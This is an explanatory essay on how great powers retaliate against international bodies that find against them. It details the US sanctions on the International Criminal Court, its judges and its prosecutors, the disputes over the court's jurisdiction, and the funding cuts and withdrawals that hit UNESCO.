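# Great-power retaliation against international bodies, and how an AI body could withstand it

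## What can a state do to an international body that finds against it?

International bodies are organisations, courts and expert panels that states set up for work they would not trust any one state to do alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants, trying war crimes or settling trade disputes. Each has a mandate, meaning the tasks its founders gave it, and a staff to carry them out. Some mandates include passing judgment on states. An adverse finding is a body's formal conclusion that a state or its officials broke a rule or did harm. Powerful states have responded to such findings, and sometimes to the prospect of one, by sanctioning the body's officials, withholding money, leaving the body or blocking appointments to it. Retaliation is any such response that harms the body or its staff.

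### How the bodies work and what they find

A typical body rests on a treaty that sets out its powers and its member states' duties. The members meet periodically to vote on the budget and the rules. Between meetings, a smaller governing board supervises the work of a permanent staff, called the secretariat. A court also has judges, and a criminal court has a prosecutor as well. Political scientists use a fairly strict definition of such organisations. Good Authority's *Good to know* lists its three requirements: at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Researchers have catalogued 534 organisations of this kind. The wider term "international body" also includes the UN Human Rights Council, which examines the record of every UN member but falls outside the strict definition because it has no independent secretariat.

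The inspectors who write a finding depend on governments that may dislike it. Member states vote on the body's budget for the next year, choose its next director and decide whether to renew its mandate.

International bodies can find against a state in several ways. A court can rule against it, as the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community did over land rights in Zimbabwe. The region's governments then suspended the tribunal. *Backlash against International Courts* (Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, 2018) calls this the most striking example of recent resistance to international courts. A criminal court can issue an arrest warrant, as the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities, did for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Inspectors can report that a site held material its owner never declared. Investigators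 can name the culprit in an attack. Other bodies publish critical reports or recommendations that are not binding.

States often dispute whether the body may judge them at all. Marc Weller, in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), sets out the long-standing principle that no international mechanism can rule authoritatively on a state's compliance unless that state has agreed to it. The ICC's treaty covers crimes on a member's territory whatever the suspect's nationality, so its prosecutors can pursue Americans, Russians or Israelis even though their governments never joined and reject this power. The court's judges have replied that its 120 founding states could create an institution with powers that hold even towards outsiders, an argument Weller finds "somewhat daring". He does accept the simpler argument that any state may already try foreigners for atrocities, so states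 should be able to pool that power. The definition of retaliation doesn't depend on who is right, because a government can be correct that a body overstepped and still be punishing it for a finding.

### Why they are exposed

An international body has no population to tax and no police force. It gets its money from governments and keeps it in commercial banks. It also buys phone lines, software and insurance, mostly from firms subject to laws it does not control.

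The exceptions that the US Treasury made to its sanctions on the ICC are a fair but partial guide to these dependencies, because officials write such exceptions to avoid or postpone the damage a sudden stop would do. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned the court as a whole on 9 October 2026, cutting it off from dollars, American financial services and American technology companies. The same day the Treasury issued four general licences, which permit dealings that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. One covers telecommunications and enterprise software, another covers pension payments, and a third concerns the court's detainees. *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), a post on a sanctions blog, reproduces the notice.

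Every international body also depends on a host state to let its staff into the country and police the street outside its building. Host states normally grant immunities, which are legal protections against local courts and authorities, but these do not oblige a foreign bank to keep the body's account open. The ICC depends on the Netherlands as its host, and the UN depends on the United States, which is also its largest financial contributor and a frequent subject of its reports.

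### Two kinds of money

Governments fund international bodies through assessed contributions, which are membership dues that a state must pay according to an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions, which a state chooses to give, often for a named purpose.

If a body has a budget of $100 million, all of it from dues, a member with a 22 per cent share owes $22 million a year. If that member does not pay, the body can claim the money as arrears but cannot use it to pay staff. If everyone else pays on time and the body spends evenly through the year, its cash runs out in the second week of October. If the member leaves altogether, it owes no further dues once the exit takes effect, and the remaining members must each pay about 28 per cent more to maintain the budget. If the same state has also been giving $10 million a year to train inspectors, it can stop immediately and owe nothing, so voluntary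 money is easier to use as a threat.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, the US share of the UN's regular budget is 22 per cent, the maximum for any member, and China's is 20 per cent. Article 17 of the UN Charter makes payment a condition of membership. Even so, at the end of April 2026 members owed the regular budget nearly $2.8 billion, of which the US owed about $2 billion. The UN's children's fund, refugee agency and food programme rely on voluntary contributions.

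### The instruments

States act against organisations they dislike in more ways than scholars used to list. *How international organizations can resist political shocks* (Duck of Minerva, 2022), for example, mentions reduced contributions, threats to withdraw and actual exit.

| Instrument | What it hits |
|---|---|
| Sanctions on officials | The bank accounts and travel of individual judges, prosecutors or experts, and often of their families |
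| Sanctions on the whole body | Its banking, software and supplies, and every company that deals with it |
| Withheld money | The payroll and the work programme, while the state stays a member |
| Exit | Future income, and the body's reach over the state that left |
| Blocked appointments or mandates | The legal power to decide: a court with too few judges cannot rule, and an expert panel without a renewed mandate closes |
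| Criminal charges or spying | The freedom of staff to travel, and the secrecy of evidence and witnesses |

A state's options depend largely on whether it belongs to the body. Only members can withhold dues, leave or block appointments. The United States, a member of the World Trade Organization, has paralysed appeals there since 2019 by blocking appointments to its appeals court, as the Oxford researcher Claas Mertens notes.

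The United States is not a member of the ICC, and only members can dissolve the court, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out. Washington has therefore combined sanctions with pressure on members. In *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026), a statement of 18 August, the U.S. State Department announced sanctions on the court's president and a senior trial lawyer, and said it expected more countries to end their funding and participation. By September more members were leaving, according to ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026).

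Some of these measures also do more harm than others to the state that uses them. A state that leaves a body loses its vote and its seat on the board. Sanctioning a handful of foreign judges does a government very little direct harm, although it may anger its allies.

### Telling retaliation from ordinary discontent

Most quarrels between states and international bodies do not arise from an adverse finding. Good Authority's *Good to know* counts 387 withdrawals from formal organisations between 1914 and 2022, and attributes two-thirds of them to a wish to negotiate change. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but stayed after winning lower costs. Canada left several organisations in the early 2010s to save money. According to Good Authority's *Brexit isn’t all that special. Here’s why nations leave international organizations*,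 Britain left the UN's industrial development organisation in 2012 after a government review found no evidence that it did much about global poverty. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission is harder to classify, because Japan plainly objected to a commission decision. But that decision was a moratorium that applied to every member, so the dispute was about policy rather than a verdict on Japan's own conduct.

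*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) tested the link between enforcement powers and withdrawal in several ways and found that bodies with tough powers do not lose members more often than others. This is decent evidence that findings seldom drive states out. It is much weaker evidence about retaliation in general, because the data record only departures and suspensions. A state angry about a report can stay in and stop paying, or can sanction the judges of a court it never joined, and neither would appear in those data.

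Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch (2018), in *Special Issue*, distinguish reactions to a specific judgment from a general resentment that governments or voters project onto a court. They also distinguish pushback, which aims to steer a court's future rulings, from backlash, which leads to major reform or dismantling. Across five case studies, they found backlash very rare and pushback widespread. Both terms cover much that is not retaliation. A government that appeals a ruling, criticises its reasoning or proposes a narrower treaty is using channels that exist for that purpose.

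To decide whether a given measure is retaliation, one can look at the reason the state gives, the timing, and the target.

A government's stated reason is the most direct evidence of whether a measure is a reprisal, but it is also the easiest to fake. A government may describe a reprisal as a way to save money, or please voters by presenting an ordinary saving as a bold stand. Timing helps to check the stated reason. The United States underpays its UN peacekeeping dues year after year partly because Congress capped payments at 25 per cent in 1994, while the UN usually assesses a slightly higher share. That part of the debt grows whatever the UN reports. China owed the regular budget $429 million in April 2026 and had paid that year's dues in full by September, which looks like ordinary lateness. The target of a measure is harder to disguise, because a government can't easily explain a measure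 that affects only the people who signed a ruling as a way to save money.

These clues sort cases into three grades:

- Declared reprisal: the state names the finding or the investigation as its reason, and the measure hits those who produced it.
- Mixed motives: the finding is one grievance among several, or the timing and target point to it while the official reason lies elsewhere.
- General retrenchment: the state cuts back across many bodies for reasons of cost, policy or sovereignty, and no particular finding explains the choice.

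The grades concern the state's motive. The body with the $100 million budget loses the same $22 million under any of them, though a different finding could have prevented the loss only in the first two cases.

The US measures against the ICC are a very clear case of declared reprisal. In the White House's *Executive Order 14203* (2025), President Trump cited the warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister and promised "tangible and significant consequences on those responsible". Later that year the United States sanctioned two appeals judges after they ruled against Israel, as reported in JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025). In October 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." That threat also concerns future findings, which is why the definition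 of retaliation includes what a body might find.

The United States had mixed motives for refusing review by the Human Rights Council. The council reviews each UN member every four to five years, and it cannot hold a review if the country sends nobody. The United States left the council in 2025 and skipped its review that November. The council moved the date to 10 November 2026, but the United States again declined and was set to become the first country to shun the process completely, according to Keaten (2026), in *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human Rights Council review*. The State Department complained of "anti-American rhetoric", an objection to what the council says about the United States. It also complained that the council fails to condemn the worst violators, a criticism that critics can make whether or not they face a review.

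Many recent US exits were part of a general retrenchment. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies at once, on the broad ground that membership was contrary to US interests. The list, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories, none of which seems likely to have found against the United States. By Good Authority's count, only six of the 66 are formal organisations as scholars define them, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the US stayed in the large institutions where it has most influence, such as the World Bank. Funding followed a similar pattern. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026)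 reports that US cuts in fiscal year 2025 reached many little-known organisations.

It is not always clear which exits belong in this grade, however. The 66 also include the UN's climate science panel and the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, and both publish conclusions that governments can find unwelcome. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) complains mainly of waste and lost sovereignty, but also says that these bodies "often criticize U.S. policies". The US exit from the Group of States against Corruption in September 2026 is similarly unclear. The group monitors whether its members meet European anti-corruption standards, and only Russia and Belarus had left it before. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) does not connect the exit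 to any particular report on the United States. It connects it to a wider retreat from bodies that the administration accuses of inefficiency, of exceeding their mandates or of "not adapting to U.S. policies", so the exit counts as general retrenchment on that evidence. A quarrel over a specific evaluation shortly before the exit would move it up to mixed motives.

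## How do US sanctions on the International Criminal Court work, and what have they done?

The United States sanctions the ICC under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which it also uses against drug cartels and hostile governments. The act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. President Trump declared such an emergency over the court in June 2020 and again in February 2025. He did not need Congress for either, and a bill that would have required sanctions on the court stalled in the Senate in January 2025. But sanctions that rest on one president's order are easy to undo, and President Biden cancelled the first set in April 2021.

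### From an executive order to a frozen account

Under the current executive order, Executive Order 14203, the Secretary of State can choose to sanction any foreigner who has directly taken part in an ICC effort to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute a "protected person" without the consent of that person's government. Protected persons are Americans and people from allied countries that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the order protects Israelis too. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then adds the foreigner to its sanctions list, a step known as designation, without holding a hearing first.

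American banks and companies must immediately freeze any of a designated person's property that they hold and report it to OFAC. They may not pay the person, sell to them or work for them. The order also bars designated people and their immediate families from entering the United States. An American who deliberately breaks the prohibitions risks up to 20 years in prison.

The sanctions also create legal risks for companies outside the US, such as Dutch banks. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions*, warns that foreigners can be liable for "causing" an American to break the sanctions. A European bank could do this by sending a sanctioned judge's payment through a bank in New York. Foreigners who give a designated person "material support", which includes ordinary goods and services, also risk designation.

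In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for violating US sanctions by moving dollars for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. A judge's current account earns a bank very little by comparison, so many banks and suppliers turn down business that the law still allows, a practice known as over-compliance. For judges who live in The Hague and keep their money in Europe, over-compliance probably does more damage than the formal freeze.

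When OFAC designates someone, it usually also issues a general licence that lets companies wind up their existing dealings with that person. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), for example, gave companies until 17 September 2026 to finish any business with the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye, both of whom the US had designated on 18 August. Any payment to either of them had to go into a blocked, interest-bearing account in the United States. An American publisher that owed Akane a fee could therefore pay it, but she could not withdraw the money. The same terms applied to any company in which the two owned half or more. Earlier licences also ran for about a month. The one for the judges designated on 5 June 2025 expired on 8 July (OFAC, 2025).

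### The designations, round by round

The first round of US sanctions came after the ICC's appeals judges ruled in March 2020 that the prosecutor could investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged torture by American soldiers and the CIA. Trump signed Executive Order 13928 three months later. On 2 September 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and on Phakiso Mochochoko, who ran the division of her office that dealt with jurisdiction. When Biden revoked the order, his administration called the sanctions "inappropriate and ineffective", although it still objected to the court's claim of jurisdiction over Americans.

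Trump signed his second order less than three months after the court issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024. Most designations since then correspond to particular rulings.

| Date | Designated | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Prosecutor Fatou Bensouda (Gambia); Phakiso Mochochoko (Lesotho) | The Afghanistan investigation |
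| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan (Britain) | His request for the Netanyahu and Gallant warrants |
| June 2025 | Judges Solomy Balungi Bossa (Uganda) and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza (Peru) | The 2020 ruling on Afghanistan |
| June 2025 | Judges Reine Alapini-Gansou (Benin) and Beti Hohler (Slovenia) | The decision to issue the warrants |
| July 2025 | UN rapporteur Francesca Albanese (Italy) | Her support for ICC prosecutions |
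| August 2025 | Judge Kimberly Prost (Canada) | The 2020 ruling on Afghanistan |
| August 2025 | Judge Nicolas Guillou (France); deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan (Fiji) and Mame Mandiaye Niang (Senegal) | The warrants and the prosecutors' defence of them |
| September 2025 | Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights | Help with the investigation of Israelis |
| December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze (Georgia) and Erdenebalsuren Damdin (Mongolia) | An appeals ruling against Israel earlier that week |
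| August 2026 | President Tomoko Akane (Japan); trial lawyer Abdoulaye Seye (Senegal) | No single ruling |
| October 2026 | The court itself | Its claim of jurisdiction over non-members |

Published totals differ because some include people and groups outside the court. According to Mr. Sanctions, the State Department counts 17 persons sanctioned under the second order before October 2026. The ICC counts 13, all of them judges and prosecutors. The other four are Albanese and the three Palestinian groups.

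In 2025, the United States sanctioned three judges for a ruling they made in 2020, even though a later prosecutor had set aside the American part of the Afghanistan investigation in 2021. A judge who rules against a powerful state may therefore still face retaliation years later, even if the case is no longer active.

The August 2026 round is the hardest to connect to a finding. According to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026), Washington sanctioned the two officials for directly engaging in efforts to prosecute people whose governments have not consented. That reason would fit much of the court's staff. Akane had sat on the panel that refused to open the Afghanistan investigation in 2019, before the appeals judges overruled it. Russia had already put her on a wanted list for her part in the warrant for Vladimir Putin. She is also a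 citizen of Japan, a close American ally and the largest contributor to the court's budget. Washington probably sanctioned her more for her office than for her record.

The court called the August sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence, according to ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026).

### What happened to the people on the list

Judges have described similar effects in interviews. Guillou told Le Monde in November 2025 that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it, citing the sanctions. He also had trouble with banks outside the United States, and with cards because the main payment networks in Europe are American. Prost told the Associated Press the following month that she had lost her credit cards, that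 e-books she had bought had vanished from her device, and that Amazon's voice assistant had stopped responding to her.

Some of these losses are small, but they are hard to predict. Nazhat Shameem Khan told the same agency that when a card fails, she can't tell whether a glitch or the sanctions caused it. The losses also include things unrelated to money held in the United States, such as a hotel room in France and a Canadian's reading.

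Karim Khan's case is the best known and the most disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that his British bank accounts had been frozen and that Microsoft had cancelled his email account, so he switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but acknowledged that the sanctioned official had lost access to its services after discussions with the court. Both versions can be true if Microsoft and the court together cut off Khan to keep everyone else connected. The case still alarmed European governments, because they use the same software.

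On 9 July 2025, the United States designated Francesca Albanese, an unpaid expert who does not work for the ICC but was appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to report on the occupied Palestinian territories. She has repeatedly urged the court to prosecute Israelis, and shortly before her designation she published a report accusing companies of profiting from Israel's conduct. The licence for winding down her affairs expired on 8 August. Members of her family later sued in Washington in *L.C. v. Trump*. An individual licence connected with that case, *LICENSE No. ICC-EO14203-2025-1405217-1*, runs until 31 August 2027. An individual licence permits only the dealings it lists, so a family that depends on one has to ask the Treasury's permission for everyday transactions.

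### What happened to investigations and partners

The court depends on outsiders for much of its evidence, but the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that several non-governmental organisations had stopped working with it, and that the leaders of one would not answer the court's emails. The court's American employees had been told that they risked arrest if they went home. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor who was leading the court's investigation into atrocities in Darfur, asked a US court for protection because the order put him at legal risk for doing his job.

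The order was aimed at two investigations, but it restricted help with all of them because the prosecutor, who is in charge of every investigation, was on the sanctions list. The restrictions therefore covered Darfur and Myanmar, which have nothing to do with the United States or Israel. Matthew Smith, the American co-founder of the human rights group Fortify Rights, said the order made him stop giving the prosecutor's office evidence about crimes against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.

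Sanctioning the Palestinian groups affected evidence more directly. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designation Updates* (2025) announced the sanctions on 4 September 2025. The three groups had collected testimony about Israeli military operations and sent material to the court. Two months later, The Intercept reported that YouTube had deleted all three groups' channels, which held more than 700 videos, and that Google had confirmed doing so to comply with US sanctions. Copies of some videos survive elsewhere, but investigators and victims lost a public archive.

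There is good evidence that the sanctions harmed individuals and American partners, but much weaker evidence that they caused any particular case to collapse. Their overall effect on the court's pace is harder to judge, because Khan's office also lost its leader for an unrelated reason. He went on leave in May 2025 during an inquiry into allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. The court's precautions with salaries, banking and software may also have prevented worse disruption.

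### The lawsuits

Designated people can hire American lawyers, because OFAC (2025) issued a general licence for certain legal services when it listed the first four judges. However, the plaintiffs who won the early cases were Americans who had not been designated themselves but feared punishment for helping people who had.

The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group in New York, and four law professors brought the first successful case. In January 2021 a federal judge in Manhattan stopped the government from enforcing the 2020 order against them. She found that it probably violated their First Amendment right to free speech, because it would have punished them for giving legal advice and support to the prosecutor's office. Biden's repeal of the order ended the dispute before a final judgment.

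Smith and another American human rights lawyer, Akila Radhakrishnan, challenged the second order in Maine. In July 2025 a federal judge there held that it probably restricted far more speech than the government's aim required, and she barred its enforcement against the two lawyers. Later that month a judge in New York barred enforcement against two law professors, Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis, on similar grounds. Rona had also been a plaintiff in the 2020 case.

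These rulings protect only the people who sued. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court sharply limited the power of lower courts to block a government policy for everyone, so an American colleague of Smith's must bring her own case to get the same protection. The rulings also left the judges and prosecutors on the sanctions list, so they gave European banks no reassurance about keeping Guillou's account.

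Foreign judges face a harder legal problem, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside the United States have no rights under the US Constitution. They can still argue that the president exceeded the powers Congress gave him, or that property they hold in the United States entitles them to fair procedure. Three ICC judges are now suing to overturn their own designations and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Overturning the order would help everyone on the list, including the court, while overturning only the designations would help just the three judges.

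### May the court try people whose governments never joined?

The American case against the court starts from the principle that a treaty can't impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. The United States never joined the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, so on this view the court has no authority over American soldiers. Human Events' *Marco Rubio announces sanctions against International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes Rubio's claim that both parties in Washington agree on this. The objection dates back to at least 2002, when Congress passed a law authorising the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the court.

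The reply is that jurisdiction follows territory. France can try an American for a murder committed in Paris without Washington's permission. Article 12 of the Rome Statute builds on that rule by giving the court power over crimes committed on a member's territory. Afghanistan joined in 2003, so the court has jurisdiction over crimes committed there after that date. The court tries individuals and places no treaty duty on the United States. It must also stand aside if a country is genuinely investigating the same crimes, so a non-member can keep its nationals from being tried in The Hague without joining the court.

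Critics of the court accept that France may try an American murderer, but they say a war crimes case is different because it usually involves judging a government's policy as well as one person's act. A member that sends such a case to The Hague asks an international body to assess the conduct of a state that never agreed to this. Marc Weller sets out a similar principle, although he accepts the argument from pooled powers.

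Two more specific objections concern whether the member had jurisdiction to give the court. Afghanistan had signed an agreement with the United States on the status of American forces, promising that only American courts would try American soldiers. Some lawyers argue that Afghanistan could not give the ICC a power it had already signed away. Others answer that Afghanistan had only promised not to use the power, and that a promise between two governments doesn't bind the court. Israel makes a similar argument about the Oslo accords of the 1990s, which left Palestinian courts without jurisdiction over Israelis. It also denies that Palestine is a state and can join the court. ICC judges ruled in 2021 that Palestine's membership was enough to give the court jurisdiction over Gaza and the West Bank.

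Sitting leaders are a separate problem because international law normally shields a serving head of government from other countries' courts. In a 2019 case about Omar al-Bashir, the recently deposed president of Sudan, the ICC's appeals judges decided that this immunity does not apply before an international court. Many scholars disagree, at least when the leader's country is not an ICC member. The territorial argument looks strong for soldiers and interrogators, but weaker for a serving prime minister like Netanyahu.

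The United States has also not consistently applied its principle that the court cannot try citizens of a country that has not consented. When the court issued a warrant for Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, Biden called it justified. Russia is not a member and had not consented, so the court's jurisdiction rested on where the crime took place, as it does for Americans in Afghanistan. Biden's opinion doesn't settle the legal question or bind the present administration, but it does make it hard to claim that Washington has always held the consent rule.

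### The designation of the whole court

In July 2026 the campaign moved from individual officials to the court itself. JURIST reported Rubio's announcement that the United States would take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* describes six measures that the State Department said it was considering, including diplomatic calls on states to withdraw and pressure on those under American military protection. According to CNN, senior officials telephoned governments to ask them to leave the court and stop funding it.

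On 9 October OFAC added the ICC itself to its sanctions list. It used the clause of the order that covers people who take a direct part in prosecuting protected persons, so Washington has designated the court for conducting its own cases. American banks and companies must freeze and report any ICC property they hold, unless a licence exempts them.

Sanctioning the court itself is a much larger step than sanctioning individuals. Before October, an American software company could serve the court as long as it avoided the thirteen sanctioned people, but now every contract with the court needs a licence. A European firm that insures the building or supplies its lifts also has to consider whether it is giving material support to a sanctioned party. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (Van den Berg, Reuters, 2026) describes the measures as punishment for companies and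 individuals who provide services to the court.

For now, a general licence prevents most of these effects. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign* (2026) lists three narrow licences, for software, pensions and detainees, and a broader one, General License 13. For 180 days, until 7 April 2027, General License 13 permits the transactions the court needs to maintain its operations. News reports therefore often say that the sanctions take effect in April, although the court has legally been on the list since October.

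The 180-day licence is meant to put pressure on governments, whereas the earlier month-long licences gave companies time to leave. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), the State Department said the 180 days allow member states to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Washington can extend the licence, narrow it or let it lapse, so it can easily renew the threat every few months. If the licence lapses, Americans who work for the court will need other permission to keep their jobs.

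The main American demand is that the court have power only over nationals of its member states. Washington also wants the court to have less power to investigate political and military leaders. Meeting the first demand would require amending Article 12. The members would have to adopt the amendment by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. Seven-eighths of them, or 110 of the 125, would then have to ratify it, and it would take effect a year later. The members could not complete this by April even if they all wanted to, so the most they could offer by then is a promise or a partial concession.

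It would also be a major concession, because the court could no longer pursue Russians for crimes in Ukraine, or the nationals of any other state that had not joined. That would give a government planning atrocities abroad a good reason never to join.

### How the member states responded

The court's members had planned to hold their annual meeting, the Assembly of States Parties, at UN headquarters in New York. In September the Assembly's governing committee, the Bureau, moved the session to The Hague. According to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), it did so because the US had sanctioned some of the court's elected officials and because visa restrictions affected some delegations and non-governmental organisations.

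The Bureau's first reply to the October designation was cautious. ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions* called for the immediate revocation of the sanctions and promised support, but included no countermeasure. Jimenez Martinez (2026) criticised this response in *Regret Is Not a Defence*. Tom Dannenbaum, a law professor at Stanford, had already called for a "clear and coordinated response" in July, in Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?* (2026).

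The Assembly met from 30 November to 7 December. Governments played down the sanctions in public, but several diplomats privately told Reuters that the members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state and government from non-member countries. Of the American arguments against the court, the one about this power has the most legal support and matters most to Netanyahu. There were no concrete plans to amend the statute.

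On the last day, the Assembly's members unanimously approved a resolution on how to deal with Washington (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). The resolution creates a contact group of up to 11 member states, including the Netherlands, to negotiate with non-members. The group's first priority is the removal of measures that threaten the court's functioning. The Assembly did not adopt the American demands.

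Unanimity had some value because members were leaving and Washington was pressing others to follow. But the resolution settles who will talk to the United States without settling what they may offer. The contact group has four months before the main licence expires.

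## What happened to UNESCO and the WHO when the United States stopped paying and left?

The United States was for decades the largest contributor to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and to the World Health Organization (WHO). It never joined the ICC, so it had no dues to withhold there and no membership to give up. It has left UNESCO twice and will leave a third time at the end of December 2026, and in January it declared its exit from the WHO complete. Most of these exits had little to do with an adverse finding against the United States, but they show how a body copes with losing its largest contributor.

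### UNESCO from 1984 to 2003

UNESCO's constitution lets any member leave by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the following year. The Reagan administration gave notice in December 1983 and left a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* lists the administration's complaints. It objected that UNESCO's members had targeted Israel and were promoting "collective peoples' rights" over individual ones. It also objected to UNESCO's support for activities in international communications that many Western governments saw as a threat to press freedom. UNESCO would not hold down its budget as Washington wanted, and American officials considered its director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, a poor manager.

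UNESCO lost about a quarter of its dues when the United States left, and Britain left a year later. UNESCO cut staff and programmes to fit its smaller income, and it also reformed its management. In September 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return, and it did so in October 2003. McHugh (2003), in *UNESCO Membership*, points out that a president can rejoin without Congress but needs Congress to fund the dues. This division of powers became very important in 2011.

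Supporters of withdrawal can fairly cite this episode, because UNESCO did change in ways Washington had asked for. But the United States stayed away for almost nineteen years, during which M'Bow left office and the Cold War ended, so the lost money was at most one of several causes of those changes. The exit barely belongs in the mixed-motives grade, because the votes on Israel were only one of Washington's grievances and concerned an ally's conduct rather than America's own.

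### The automatic cut of 2011

Two laws that the president could not waive made the next cut automatic. In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) applied to join UNESCO, and in 1990 Congress banned funding for the UN or any specialised agency that gave the PLO the same standing as a member state. A second law, in 1994, banned contributions to any UN-affiliated organisation that admitted as a state a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood".

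UNESCO postponed the Palestinian application for 22 years. On 31 October 2011, its General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States voted against, but it had one vote like every other member and no veto. The Obama administration immediately stopped paying UNESCO.

The timing made the loss worse. The United States used to pay each calendar year's dues from the budget for the fiscal year that began that October, so UNESCO had gone through most of 2011 expecting about $79 million that never came. It ended the year $72 million short. It then cut its regular budget for 2012–13 by 29 per cent, from $653 million to $465 million, although the American share of dues was only 22 per cent. The 2011 shortfall probably explains much of the difference.

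According to the Congressional Research Service, UNESCO Director-General Irina Bokova abolished more than 40 posts and left many others empty. At the end of 2012, 311 of the 1,854 regular-budget posts were vacant. She cut staff travel by 73 per cent and spending on consultants by 70 per cent. She launched an emergency fund that had raised $75.1 million from governments and other donors by late 2013, slightly less than one year of American dues. By then, she said, UNESCO had balanced its books but no longer had the resources for its full mandate.

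The loss of US dues threatened some work that Washington valued, such as tsunami warnings and Holocaust education. Other countries paid for many such programmes through voluntary contributions. Japan, for example, funded literacy classes for Afghan soldiers. But the offices that ran those classes depended on the regular budget, so a cut in dues could still disrupt a programme that had its own donor.

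The United States also lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in November 2013, as members do once they owe more than their dues for the current and previous years. It could no longer vote on the budget or the choice of director-general, although it kept its seat and vote on the smaller Executive Board. In 2013 and 2014, President Obama asked Congress for power to waive the two laws, but Congress did not grant it. Opponents of a waiver said it would give Palestine a "green light" to join other UN agencies. *Do Not Reward UNESCO for Granting the Palestine Authority Membership* (Schaefer, 2012) added that UNESCO's members had voted to admit Palestine despite a clear warning about US funding.

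UNESCO admitted Palestine despite the warning and has kept it as a member since the cut. The cut was not retaliation under the test in the first section, because admitting a new member is not a finding that anyone broke a rule. In every other respect it resembles a declared reprisal, since Congress had defined the offence and the penalty more than fifteen years in advance.

### The second exit and the third

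President Trump gave notice in October 2017 that the United States would leave UNESCO, and it left at the end of 2018. The State Department cited anti-Israel bias, the need for reform and America's mounting arrears, which America's own laws had created. UNESCO lost no further income, because the United States had paid nothing since 2011.

To return as a paying member, the United States had to change its law. Congress included a waiver in its 2023 spending act, and the Biden administration invoked it in May 2023, saying this would promote American national interests (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO*, 2023). The United States rejoined in July. Palestine had remained a member throughout, so the United States returned without winning the original dispute. Its absence had also helped China. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025)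 notes that China had become the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget by 2020.

On 22 July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO for a third time. It objected to Palestine's membership, to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals. None of these objections concerned a UNESCO finding against the United States, and the announcement came during a review of American membership in all international organisations, so it counts as part of a general withdrawal from such bodies rather than retaliation for a finding.

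UNESCO was better prepared this time. Director-General Audrey Azoulay said that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018 and that the United States now provided only 8 per cent of the total budget, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). Cottiero and Haggard describe this reduced reliance on American money as protection against "America risk". The American share has been as high as 40 per cent at some other UN agencies, such as the World Food Programme.

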